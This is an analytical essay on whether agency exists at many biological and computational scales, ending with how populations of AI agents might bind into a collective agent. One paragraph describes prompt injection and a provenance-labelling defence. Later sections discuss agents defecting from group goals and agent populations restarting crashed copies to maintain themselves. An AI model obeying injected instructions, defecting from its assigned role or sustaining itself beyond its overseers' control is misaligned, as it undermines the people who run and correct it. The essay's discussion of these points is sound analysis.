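Some biologists and philosophers hold that an organism cannot be part of a larger organism. Mann discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's milder version, in which a part becomes less of an organism as the whole absorbs more of the part's metabolism. On this view, if a beehive is an organism, each honeybee is less of one. Mann finds this hard to accept, because a honeybee's anatomy is much like that of the blue-banded bee, which lives alone and is an organism on any definition.

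She solves this by distinguishing the organism from the main agent. An organism has a single connected metabolism, which a honeybee has and a hive lacks. The main agent is whatever the parts' control processes ultimately keep in existence. She accepts that cells and organs have their own goals too, and argues that they need them. An immune response, for instance, requires cells to detect and deal with local damage without waiting for instructions. But the body also makes some of its cells kill themselves for the good of the whole. So one can find goals at every level of a body and still think that one level has priority.

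### Keeping every level open

The argument from interventions supports the claim that no level is privileged in advance, but not the claim that every level is an agent, since investigation may show that only some levels are.

Hoel's method illustrates the difference, because it considers every possible grouping of a system's states but rejects most of them. The four states in the example can be grouped in 15 ways, counting the one that leaves them all separate. Merging A, B and C gives 1 bit of effective information, but merging A with D gives only about 0.07 bits, because A and D lead to different places. Merging all four gives none. Even the best grouping offers no evidence of an agent, because the system stays in G only for lack of a transition out of it, and nothing detects or corrects an error.

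## The objection that the view finds agents everywhere

An investigator who rules out no level in advance, and who grants a goal even to a thermostat, may seem bound to find agents wherever she looks. The simplest version of this complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has a goal if it corrects errors through feedback, or if people find it useful to treat it as having one.
2. Almost everything meets one of these conditions.
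3. A concept that applies to almost everything explains nothing.
4. Therefore, saying that a tissue has a goal explains nothing.

If the criterion for agency is feedback, the second premise is false, because rocks, puddles and traffic jams do not correct errors. The premise is closer to the truth if the criterion is usefulness and the standard is low, since a driver may find it convenient to say that her car doesn't want to start. Levin sets a higher standard. He requires that describing something as an agent give better prediction and control than rival descriptions do.

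The third premise is too strong. A property that everything has can still explain things if it varies in amount. Everything has a temperature, yet temperature explains why butter melts, because some things are hotter than others and a thermometer can measure the difference. Agency could explain things in the same way if it came in measurable amounts. Levin says that agency comes in degrees, so this reply to the objection depends largely on whether anyone can measure them.

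In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims answers the related worry that cognition becomes a trivial notion if every organism has it. He points out that even if every organism does something cognitive, not everything it does is cognitive. A bacterium that steers towards food behaves differently from one that drifts in a current. He would rank such behaviour by how far into the future an organism's internal states are directed.

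### Whether agency has a research programme

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed activity that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. They find no evidence that this idea can advance experimental research. In their view, feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same behaviour better.

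DiFrisco and Gawne also warn against circular explanations. If someone says that a flatworm regrew its head because it had the goal of having one, and her only evidence for the goal is the new head, she has explained nothing. They therefore ask for a detectable feature of the system, other than the outcome, that corresponds to the goal. They doubt that anyone can identify one without appealing to natural selection.

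Ethyl oleate in a honeybee colony seems to meet this demand. Researchers can measure and change it without knowing how it evolved, and the amount depends on how many foragers the colony has. The flatworm's voltage pattern meets it less well, because nobody has shown that the pattern predicts how many heads a cryptic worm will grow. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that ethyl oleate is just part of a feedback mechanism. But on the cybernetic account a goal is the set point of such a mechanism, so the two sides would then agree about the bees and disagree only about whether to call the set point a goal.

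The science writer Philip Ball replied to them in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, where he treats agency as a phenomenon to explain, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and not as a rival to natural selection. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will chase one or which way the hare will turn, because that depends on hunger, terrain and recent experience. Ball wants a theory of how organisms combine such factors and settle conflicts between their goals.

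This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection makes agency redundant, but a weaker one to the objection that agency has no research programme, because the theory Ball wants does not exist yet. Plants also share much of their machinery for photosynthesis, whereas a fox's brain and the chemistry of a single cell may have little in common beyond feedback.

One of Ball's examples shows why the mechanism matters. He describes a "phage" that tracks and consumes a bacterium. This fits a white blood cell, which follows the chemicals that a bacterium gives off. But biologists usually use "phage" to mean a bacteriophage, a virus that drifts at random until it bumps into a bacterium. Someone who saw only the moment of contact might think that both the cell and the virus had chased the bacterium.

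Ball's defence also covers less than Levin's view. He mainly defends the agency of whole organisms, and he grants that some writers overreach when they apply the idea to development and evolution.

### Lineage, organisation and discrete kinds

Biologists often classify body parts by descent rather than function, so they group a bat's wing with a human arm and not with a fly's wing, which evolved separately. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, argues that scientists should classify cognitive abilities by descent too. *Stentor* and dogs both habituate, but on this approach that doesn't settle whether they have the same ability or two unrelated ones.

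In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, and that success in the laboratory has to justify the claim. This doesn't answer Figdor, because the success of the same tools on two systems is no evidence that the systems share an ancestor. The same equations, for example, describe a swinging pendulum and some electrical circuits. Levin's side has a better reply in particular cases, such as the spacing effect in kidney cells. Figdor could accept comparing these cells with neurons, because both inherited the same protein, CREB.

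Figdor (2024), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, later described three ways of thinking about cognition, based on humans, on cybernetics and on evolutionary descent. She considers each a valid basis for a research programme, so her objection applies mainly to people who switch between them without noticing, for example by arguing that because two systems pass the same test, one's ability must have evolved from the other's.

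Johannes Jaeger, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, has defended the idea that organisms have agency, but he objects to extending it as Levin does. His blog post "Why TAME is lame" refers to Levin's "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (TAME). According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology* (2024), Jaeger's basic criticism is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. He may well be right, since several chemical signals also affect how many heads a flatworm grows. But a tissue that relied mostly on chemical signals could still have a set point.

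Jaeger's other disagreement is more directly relevant to triviality. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describes his view that organisms differ fundamentally from machines, and his argument that people could not seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts. If only organisms are agents, the thermostat is not an agent, but many of Levin's cases also become doubtful because a tissue is not an organism.

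Others hold that cognition falls into a few discrete kinds, each requiring a particular architecture, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols. Solé, Levin and colleagues answer that experiments should decide where the tools of behavioural science help. Levin told Thought Economics that evolution and embryonic development make a continuum the null hypothesis, the one to accept until evidence counts against it.

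Solé and colleagues' own maps of cognitive systems show clusters with large gaps between them. Someone who believes in discrete kinds could see the gaps as boundaries between kinds, but Solé and colleagues attribute them to accidents of evolution, physical limits and designs that engineers have not yet tried. The maps can't settle this. The first, for instance, has no measured scale and places systems only relative to one another. Building systems that fill a gap would be evidence for the continuum, while repeated failure to build them would favour discrete kinds.

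### Whether a useful goal is a real one

Light bends when it passes from air into water. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that one can correctly predict the angle by assuming that light takes the quickest route to its destination, and physicists still use this assumption. Light travels more slowly in water, so the quickest route has a shorter stretch in water than a straight line would, just as a lifeguard can reach a swimmer sooner by running further along the beach and swimming less.

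Yet the light has no destination. The physicist chooses the end point, and if a board blocks the path, the light doesn't take another route to that point. Describing something in terms of goals can therefore be useful even when it has no goal, which is why a perturbation test matters.

The usefulness of ascribing a goal also depends on what investigators know, as it does in Dennett's intentional stance. If having a goal consisted only in that usefulness, a flatworm growing a new head would lose its goal once biologists could predict the head better from the steps of its growth, even though nothing in the worm had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that goal ascriptions are relative to an observer. This is consistent, but it makes the goal a poor explanation of why the head grew, since the worm was growing heads before anyone observed it.

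The usefulness rule works better as a guide to where to look. If attributing a goal to a tissue helps investigators predict what it will do, they have a reason to search for an error signal, and finding one would show that the goal is more than a convenient description. The rule also needs a record of cases where attributing a goal did not help. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the search for intelligence in unfamiliar systems an IQ test for the observer, which allows a defender of the view to blame any negative result on the investigator. The results would be more convincing if Levin's group said beforehand what would make them stop attributing a goal to a system.

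### Experiments with and without the vocabulary

Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik make a stronger claim in "Mind Everywhere", a two-part paper in *Biological Theory*. In the second part, they argue that current approaches to goal-directedness can't accommodate the results in a way that usefully guides experiments, so biologists need concepts such as intelligence and cognition. The intelligent-design outlet Science and Culture Today quotes the second part in *The Levin Teleology Revolution Is Here* (2026).

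The history of the flatworm experiments only partly supports this claim. Marsh and Beams changed the polarity of planarians with an electric field in 1947, long before anyone spoke of basal cognition. A biologist interested in how cells communicate could have closed the gap junctions between a worm's cells without supposing that the worm had goals. Recutting normal-looking worms weeks later is a less obvious step. The idea of a hidden memory suggests it, but so does the idea of a switch with two stable states.

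The psychology of learning has a better claim to have led to new experiments. Kukushkin and colleagues looked in kidney cells for the spacing effect, which was known from research on human memory. Biswas and colleagues looked for Pavlovian conditioning in models of gene networks, and it is hard to see why anyone would have paired the signals in that way without the example of Pavlov's dogs. These studies are evidence against the view that psychological vocabulary has no experimental use.

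An idea can suggest a good experiment and still be false. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines by treating heat as a fluid that falls from a hot body to a cold one. His central result still holds, but the fluid does not exist. To test Levin and Resnik's claim, one could give two teams the same description of an untried treatment. One team would reason in terms of goals and memory, the other in terms of feedback and stable states, and both would publish their predictions before the experiment.

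### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to supply the missing measure of degree. They define a problem space by its possible states, the moves between them, the constraints on those moves, a way of scoring states, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system can look. Intelligence is then the efficiency with which a system searches this space:

K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own search)

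A system that does no better than a blind search, which chooses its moves at random, has a *K* of 0, and each additional unit means it is ten times more efficient. If a search has two independent stages, and the system is ten times more efficient than blind search at one and a hundred times more efficient at the other, its total *K* is 1 + 2 = 3.

Their first example is a *Dictyostelium* amoeba that follows a chemical to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that a blind search would take about *L*²/*D*, where *L* is the distance and *D* measures how quickly the cell spreads by random crawling. With *D* between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, the search would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. They say a real cell takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times more efficient, and *K* is between 2.2 and 2.3.

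The figure of 100 seconds looks too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say the cell pushes out a projection about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each projection moved the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take 500 seconds.

The blind search is a bigger problem. The formula *L*²/*D* estimates how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point, in any direction. Finding a particular patch of food takes much longer, because the cell usually wanders off the wrong way. If the patch has radius *a* and lies in a round dish of radius *R*, which is much larger than *L*, the average time is about

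(R² / 2D) × ln(L / a)

The table uses a *D* of 30 square micrometres per minute throughout, and a patch with a radius of 10 micrometres:

| Assumptions | Blind search (seconds) | Cell's search (seconds) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chis-Ciure and Levin's | 20,000 | 100 | 2.3 |
| The same, with the slower cell | 20,000 | 500 | 1.6 |
| Slower cell, patch in a dish of radius 1 mm | 2.3 million | 500 | 3.7 |
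| Slower cell, patch in a dish of radius 2 mm | 9.2 million | 500 | 4.3 |

Moving the food to a bigger dish raises the amoeba's score, although the cell does exactly the same thing in both.

The second example is the flatworm whose head regrows able to tolerate barium. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts changed in activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance depends on changing the right ten of them, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take

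(5.6 × 10²⁷ / 100,000) × 30 hours ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ seconds

The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so *K* is about 21.

Nobody has measured how many genes must change, and ten is only an assumption. The number of candidates is uncertain too. When Kapsetaki and colleagues later compared individual worms, they found 132 genes that differed. The same calculation then gives very different results:

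| Candidate genes | Genes that must change | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | 21 |
| 2,700 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,700 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 132 | 10 | 8 |

If only two genes matter, the worm does hardly better than chance. *K* would also fall if many different combinations worked, since a blind search would then succeed sooner.

The calculation also assumes that a partly correct combination gives the cells no help. Someone opening a lock with ten dials of ten digits each may need ten billion tries if she can test only complete combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, she needs at most a hundred. Her *K* is then about 8, but much of that score is due to the clicks. Similarly, if each correct change in a flatworm's genes slightly relieves a cell's stress, the cells may be solving a much easier problem than the number of combinations suggests. If they rely on a general stress response,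 they may not be searching at all, but they would still get the same score.

Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that *K* is only as good as its baseline, and say its virtue is that using it requires investigators to state their assumptions. That is a real advantage, but because *K* depends on the baseline, an amoeba's score of 2 and a flatworm's score of 21 don't belong on one scale. Comparisons are safest when two systems face the same problem with the same baseline. But then the baseline cancels out, and the difference in *K* depends only on how efficiently each system reached the goal, which investigators could have compared without defining *K*.

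### Water and sorting programs

Suppose a drop of water is 100 steps from the bottom of a narrow channel. If it moved at random and could not go above its starting point, it would need 100², or 10,000, steps on average to reach the bottom. Running downhill, it needs 100, so its *K* is 2, close to the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that their definition scores states by a system's own goals, and that water has none. This excludes the water, but someone must then decide whether a system has a goal before calculating *K*, so *K* can't be evidence that the system has one.

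They could also treat gravity as one of the constraints that the blind search must obey. The blind drop would then run downhill as well, and *K* would be 0. But an amoeba's response to chemicals is also a physical process, so anyone who counts gravity as part of the water's problem has to explain why this response is part of the amoeba's strategy and not its problem. *K* doesn't provide a reason, but the organisational account does, since the amoeba builds and maintains its own sensors.

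Measuring *K* again after blocking the usual route would help. Water that runs into a deep enough hollow stays there, and its search never ends. A system with competency should find another way and keep a high score. *K* would then measure the result of a perturbation test, which is closer to what Levin means by intelligence.

A sorting program is a harder case because it can handle some obstacles. Bubble sort, one of the simplest, swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. A list of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and a search by random swaps would take roughly that many steps. Bubble sort never needs more than 4,950 swaps, so its *K* is at least 154. If *K* measured intelligence on a single scale, these few lines of code would rank far above a flatworm.

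Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin studied sorting programs in which each number follows the sorting rule for itself, with no central control. They also "damaged" some numbers so that those numbers could not carry out the rule. The remaining numbers sorted themselves more reliably than the conventional programs did. Sometimes the list became less orderly before it improved, which the researchers described as delayed gratification. When they mixed numbers that followed two different sorting rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster for a while, although neither rule includes an instruction to cluster.

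Whether a list gets worse before it gets better can depend on how one scores it. This example uses ordinary bubble sort, with no damaged numbers:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in the right order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The list gets worse and then recovers by the first score, but improves at every step by the second. The rule is the same in both columns, and it doesn't compare a present loss with a later gain. Zhang and colleagues also reported larger setbacks when there was more damage, which is more interesting because it suggests a response to the obstacle. To meet Watson's criterion, the setbacks would also have to occur where they help the numbers move past the damage.

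The clustering may also arise simply because numbers that follow different rules move at different speeds. Runners and walkers who start a charity race together likewise separate along the course and mix again at the finish, without trying to stay with their own kind. An experimenter could equalise the speeds and see whether the clusters disappear.

The programs do correct errors, since each number compares itself with others and moves if the order is wrong, so the numbers have very simple goals in the cybernetic sense. The list can become sorted without having a goal of its own, just as many bees, each responding separately to temperature, can keep a hive at a steady temperature.

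### The Platonic space hypothesis

Levin thinks that surprises of this kind need a deeper explanation. Levin (2025), in *Platonic space*, introduced thoughts that he called "speculative, very much in flux" about where the patterns of life and mind come from. Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, turned them into three hypotheses about a non-physical space of patterns:

- The patterns range from static mathematical truths to active ones, some of which are kinds of minds.
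- A mind is related to its body as mathematical facts are related to the physical world.
- Machines as well as living things benefit from the "ingression", or entry, of these patterns into the physical world.

Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) reports that Levin says none of his many unpopular positions has met more resistance than this one.

He sets out his reasoning in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026). Some facts, such as the distribution of prime numbers, are not physical, and changing the constants of physics would not alter them. People discover these facts rather than invent them. They matter to biology because evolution can exploit them without having to create them.

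Periodical cicadas are a well-known example of the last step. They emerge every 13 or 17 years, and some biologists think that these prime numbers help them avoid predators. A predator with a five-year cycle could meet a 15-year cicada every time the cicada emerged, but a 17-year cicada only once in 85 years. If this is right, a fact about numbers helps explain the cicadas' timing, but natural selection alone still produces that timing, by removing cicadas with worse cycles.

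In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin uses two definitions of a cause to argue that such facts are causes. The first defines a cause as whatever gives the most insightful explanation of an effect. The second, which resembles Woodward's, defines it as something that would have changed the effect if it had been altered. Levin thinks the patterns meet both definitions. But nobody can alter the fact that 17 is prime, and his own argument relies on physics being unable to change such facts. The first definition fits better, though it counts any good mathematical explanation as a cause.

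The step from numbers to minds is the least secure. Levin cites networks that can undergo Pavlovian conditioning as a hint that some patterns are themselves slightly intelligent. When such a network learns, its physical state changes, but the mathematical truth about what a network of that kind would do stays the same. A mind that learns has to change, so it can't be a timeless truth of this sort. If Levin's active patterns change, they are less like mathematical truths than his second hypothesis requires.

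Critics have attacked Levin's hypothesis from opposite sides. The anonymous blog post *Constraint, Not Ingression* (Dilettante Miscelanea, 2026) argues that physical constraints explain all of Levin's examples and that the same forms recur in different materials because the same constraints apply. This explanation is simpler, so Levin needs a prediction that it doesn't make. *Burgess’s Ultimate Engineering Challenges Maverick Michael Levin* (Science and Culture Today, 2026) asks why the patterns yield only optimal designs and concludes that a designer must have chosen them. But living things are not uniformly optimal, and natural selection removes many of the worse designs. Levin himself distances his ideas from intelligent design.

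The multiscale view doesn't depend on Levin's hypothesis about Platonic space. He published his scale-free account in 2019, six years before he began to speak publicly about the hypothesis. The findings on two-headed worms and gap junctions, and the concept of a cognitive light cone, mean the same whether or not mathematical truths exist outside the physical world. Even the claim that a machine can have a goal requires only that the machine use feedback. Levin needs the hypothesis for a different claim, that minds are patterns that bodies receive rather than create. Someone could accept that claim and still believe that whole animals are the only agents.

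## What could bind AI agents into a larger agent

If having a goal requires only feedback, a group of computer programs could have a goal that none of them has individually. AI agents are more promising candidates for such a group than sorting programs because they can exchange and revise plans.

Most current AI agents use a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An agent is a running copy of a model plus software that lets it act, for instance by searching the web or editing a file. Each copy works from its own context, which contains its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its actions. A population of agents is several such copies that exchange messages or files, and they can be copies of the same model or of different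 models.

Ten copies of an AI agent that work on the same problem may be only an aggregate, like the commuters in the railway station. They would need a binding mechanism to form a collective agent.

### Five candidate mechanisms

Copies of one model have the same weights, much as the cells of a body have the same genome. But natural selection favours cells that sacrifice themselves for the body only because the body's offspring carry the same genes, and a copy of a model normally has no offspring. Identical copies can also work against each other, as when a chess program plays itself and each copy tries to win. Common weights do make copies respond alike to the same situation, but street lamps also all turn on at dusk, so responding alike isn't enough to form a group.

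*Shared memory.* Agents can write to a common file or message board, much as cells release chemicals that their neighbours detect. But messages usually carry the sender's name, unlike the ions that pass between cells through gap junctions, so an agent can ignore a sender it distrusts.

Engineers have good reason to keep track of who sent each message. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone hides instructions in a document, and an agent that reads it obeys them as if they came from its user. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proposes a defence based on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from invaders. Each piece of information would carry a label recording its source, and nothing in the text could raise its level of trust. If signals without such labels help bind cells together, as Levin thinks, this defence would also make AI agents harder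 to bind.

*Shared reward.* During training, developers can score a group of agents on their joint result, which resembles the shared fate of a body's cells. Suppose that an agent can raise the team's score by *b* at a cost of *c* to itself, perhaps a penalty for using more computing time. If every agent receives the whole team score, helping pays when *b* is greater than *c*. If *n* agents divide the score equally, it pays only when

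b / n > c

With ten agents, the gain must be more than ten times what the contributing agent gives up. A joint score can also reward an agent that contributed nothing. A body's cells share a fate for as long as the body lives, but language models usually receive no reward after training, so any cooperation that remains is a habit from training.

*An orchestrating agent.* One agent can divide up a task, assign the parts to others and assemble their results. No known cell does this in a regrowing limb. The group may coordinate, but its goal could simply be the orchestrator's. Central control is also fragile. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) gives the example of a drone swarm that falls apart if it loses its leader. Drones that coordinate with their neighbours can stay together after losing any one of them.

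*Direct exchange of internal states.* Before a language model produces a word, it represents its context as long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its calculation, combined its activations with another model's, and let it continue. This often gave better answers than having the models exchange text.

This transfer of activations is the nearest equivalent of a gap junction, because if the software averages the activations, no one can tell from the result alone what either model contributed. But the transfer in this experiment went only one way, so unlike a coupled cell, a model that disrupted another would not disrupt itself. Different models may also represent the same information differently, so their activations may need translating.

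### Patterns that regrow

Simpler programs show more clearly how software can bind identical units together. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states according to a local rule. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network supplies the rule.

The best-known version began when Levin wrote to Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher famous for software that turned ordinary photographs into dreamlike images (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Levin asked whether something similar could help make sense of organisms. With two of Mordvintsev's colleagues, they published a model in 2020 that *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes as the shared basis for most recent work.

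*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) uses a typical design. Each cell's state is 16 numbers. Four set its colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) explains that hidden numbers can carry information between cells. At each step, a cell combines its own 16 numbers with 32 that summarise how the states around it vary across and down the grid. A network with about 8,000 adjustable numbers turns these 48 inputs into a change in the cell's state. Only a random selection of cells updates at each step, so the pattern can't depend on cells updating in sync.

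To train the network, the software grows a pattern from one cell, compares it with a target picture, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Every cell uses the same network. After training, about 500 living cells form the picture, and they can regrow a damaged part if the training included damage.

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of training. When they trained patterns only to grow, some later exploded or decayed, although a few could regrow parts. Patterns trained to last often gained some ability to regrow without being trained for it, and training with damage made this ability much stronger. However, *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that textures regrow less reliably as the damaged area gets larger.

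These cells have the unmarked signals that language-model agents usually lack, because the 32 summary numbers don't identify which neighbour contributed what. The cells also can't defect, since they all follow the same rule and none gains anything by following a different one.

### Whose goal the pattern is

A programmer supplied the target picture, but a system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it. A homeowner sets a thermostat, and it keeps correcting the temperature while she is out. A grid can likewise regrow a lizard long after the programmer has stopped comparing it with the picture. If the lizard is a goal, it is the grid's goal, not any single cell's, because each cell responds only to its immediate surroundings.

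Regrowth doesn't prove that the lizard shape is a goal. The pattern was compared with the target during training, and the finished rule may simply settle into a stable state shaped like a lizard. A sceptic would say that the flatworm's voltage switch also just settles into a stable state. A programmer can read and change every hidden number, so she can investigate this much more easily than a biologist can. She could hold the hidden numbers beside a wound at the values they have in an intact pattern. If regrowth then failed, those numbers would probably be part of an error signal.

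*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) deliberately builds in such a signal. The software gives each simulated cell the identity of the shape it belongs to, and the cell reports whether a neighbour is damaged and in which of six directions. These reports were correct more than 90 per cent of the time, and the system could also guide the rebuilding of a shape from a few seed cells. An experimenter could falsify the reports to see whether the cells stopped too early or kept building past the finished shape.

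On the organisational account, the goal remains the programmer's whatever the results of these tests, because the grid doesn't need to look like a lizard to keep running.

### Theories of agents within agents

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wants a mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", in which agents contain other agents. The theory would treat a company and its employees as the same type of mathematical object. The company could have beliefs that its employees lack, and goals about the employees, such as making them more loyal. Kulveit compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of the subject but had no common mathematics. He would also apply the theory inside a single AI, where one part might favour helpful answers and another harmless ones.

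A simple game shows why such a theory is hard to build. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. The first wins if the results differ, and the second wins if they match. Each expects the other to predict and exploit any definite choice, so tossing a coin is each agent's best option. If the pair were one agent, it would control both choices. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their value to the pair is the average of the four. The pair could do at least as well by choosing the best result outright, so no goal makes two tosses its single best choice, even though each agent had a good reason to toss.

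Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed "coalitional agency" in 2025. He thinks of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate, each of which is itself a coalition. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because each layer of a hierarchy could work differently, in which case the hierarchy would not be scale-free.

Ngo's starting point is a weakness in the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value every slice of cake equally and form a coalition to share ten slices. By a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, a rational coalition that respects their preferences should maximise a weighted sum:

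w × (Alice's slices) + (1 − w) × (Bob's slices)

The coalition gives all ten slices to Alice if *w* is more than one half and to Bob if it is less. At exactly one half, it is indifferent to who gets them, so it never prefers a fair split.

Defenders of the standard theory reply that someone who values every slice equally should be content with an even chance of getting all ten. If each extra slice is worth less than the last, the formula does recommend sharing. Ngo answers that both members would still have reason to exaggerate their needs, and that whoever lost out would have reason to leave. He suggests that coalitions instead agree on procedures that reward honesty, such as "I cut, you choose".

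Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, and suppose that it favours the outcomes it considers likely. To combine two agents with equal weight, they multiply the probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For example, two agents might be deciding what to do next with a report:

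| | Finish it | Add a chart | Add a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Combined | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of its own probabilities, weighted by how often each outcome will occur. Alone, each agent scores −0.36. Both gain in the combination, scoring −0.32 each, because it concentrates on the outcome they both prefer. If they simply averaged their probabilities, each would score −0.45.

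Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Their own method has the same limit when two agents disagree about only two possible outcomes, because the combined probability lies between the two agents' probabilities and moves at least one agent away from its favourite. With three or more outcomes, their method can benefit every agent.

The weak point is the assumption that an agent favours what it expects. Lee and colleagues base it on how language models learn, but this training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to text that people wrote, not for making its predictions come true. Similarly, a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. In the example, finishing the report was also each agent's preferred outcome from the beginning, so the combination served a goal that its members already had.

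### Control and defection

Bennett asks which parts of a system can adapt. In his terms, spreading work across many computer chips distributes the work but does not delegate control, because a removed chip does not keep pursuing the system's objectives. Cells adapt on their own, which Bennett argues lets bodies adapt more efficiently than most current AI.

His main theorem, the "Law of the Stack", concerns systems in which one layer runs on another, as software runs on a chip. He calls a layer's policy "weaker" the more options it leaves open. The theorem limits how many options the layer above can have:

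options above ≤ 2^(options below)

The proof works by counting combinations. Each option in the lower layer becomes a building block for the layer above, and *n* blocks have at most 2ⁿ combinations. Three options in the lower layer therefore allow at most eight in the upper one, and a layer can have 1,000 options only if the layer beneath it has at least ten.

The theorem gives only limited support to Bennett's conclusion about AI. The limit rises so quickly with the number of options in the lower layer that 300 options would allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A chip whose design never changes can still leave an enormous number of options open. The theorem shows that the lower layer must not be too restrictive, but it doesn't show that letting that layer adapt will improve the layer above. Bennett proposes to test whether it does by varying which layers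 can adapt.

Bennett also describes how too much control can split a group. Suppose three agents must save their results in a common format. The first can use text or a spreadsheet, the second a spreadsheet or a database, and the third all three formats. If an orchestrator forbids spreadsheets, the only format they all share, the group can no longer work together, although the third agent can still work with either of the others. Bennett compares such a breakdown to cancer and recommends the loosest constraints that still let the group do its job.

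That advice suits a group that can't find a workable plan, but not a group with a member that prefers to cheat. The *Dictyostelium* cheats belonged to slugs that could form a stalk and spores. Looser control would have made cheating easier. Evolutionary biologists would instead recommend policing or aligning the members' interests more closely.

Pezzulo and Levin think defection is always a risk when parts have their own goals. The larger system has to shape its parts' options and rewards so that they serve its goals while pursuing their own. Pezzulo and Levin write that "robot cancer is not an issue" for now, because engineers build machines from parts with very little autonomy, but that this could change. Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, similarly say that computers can't break down as a body does in cancer, because their parts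 are passive.

This describes a computer's chips well, but it is less convincing for a population of language-model agents, which can each carry out a long task with its own instructions. If an agent put its own assignment ahead of the group's, that would be closer to defection than any hardware fault is. Banu classifies an agent stuck in an endless loop under "oncology", but such an agent may be wasting resources without pursuing any narrower goal, which would not be defection.

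Pezzulo and Levin nevertheless recommend building AI from partly autonomous components, because they expect such systems to be more flexible and resilient. If they are right about defection, this autonomy also makes the systems harder to hold together.

### Doubts about the parts and the whole

A sceptic can reply that the components of these systems need not be agents. Software developers may call a program an "agent" even if it only summarises a document and stops. Sometimes one model could do the work of five such "agents" by following five sets of instructions in turn, and calling the system a team of five would then explain nothing more. Banu's comparison is consistent with this objection, because it matches a single capability with a gene and only a complete agent with a cell.

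Banu describes genes and AI capabilities with the same mathematics, as things that produce an output and then wait for particular kinds of input. Banu claims only that the interfaces are alike, not the mechanisms. The comparison may help engineers arrange components, but it doesn't show that any of them has a goal, since a vending machine also fits the description.

The sceptic's point doesn't rule out a collective agent. The cells of a neural cellular automaton are hardly agents, yet the grid can restore a pattern. The sceptic's point counts more strongly against theories such as Kulveit's and Ngo's, which require both the parts and the whole to be agents.

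Defenders of the organisational account object to calling either individual AI systems or a collective of them agents. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that organisms must find food, avoid being eaten and make their own chemical components. They think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and attribute any appearance of it to the people who built them.

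Pezzulo and Levin agree that self-maintenance is largely missing from present AI and list it as a future milestone. A population of agents could take a small step towards it by restarting copies that crash and repairing the software they all run on. Each copy would then depend on the others, but people would still have to supply the chips and electricity. Animals also depend on food they did not make, so needing outside supplies doesn't by itself rule out self-maintenance. But an animal turns its food into new body parts, whereas the agents would not make the machines they run on.

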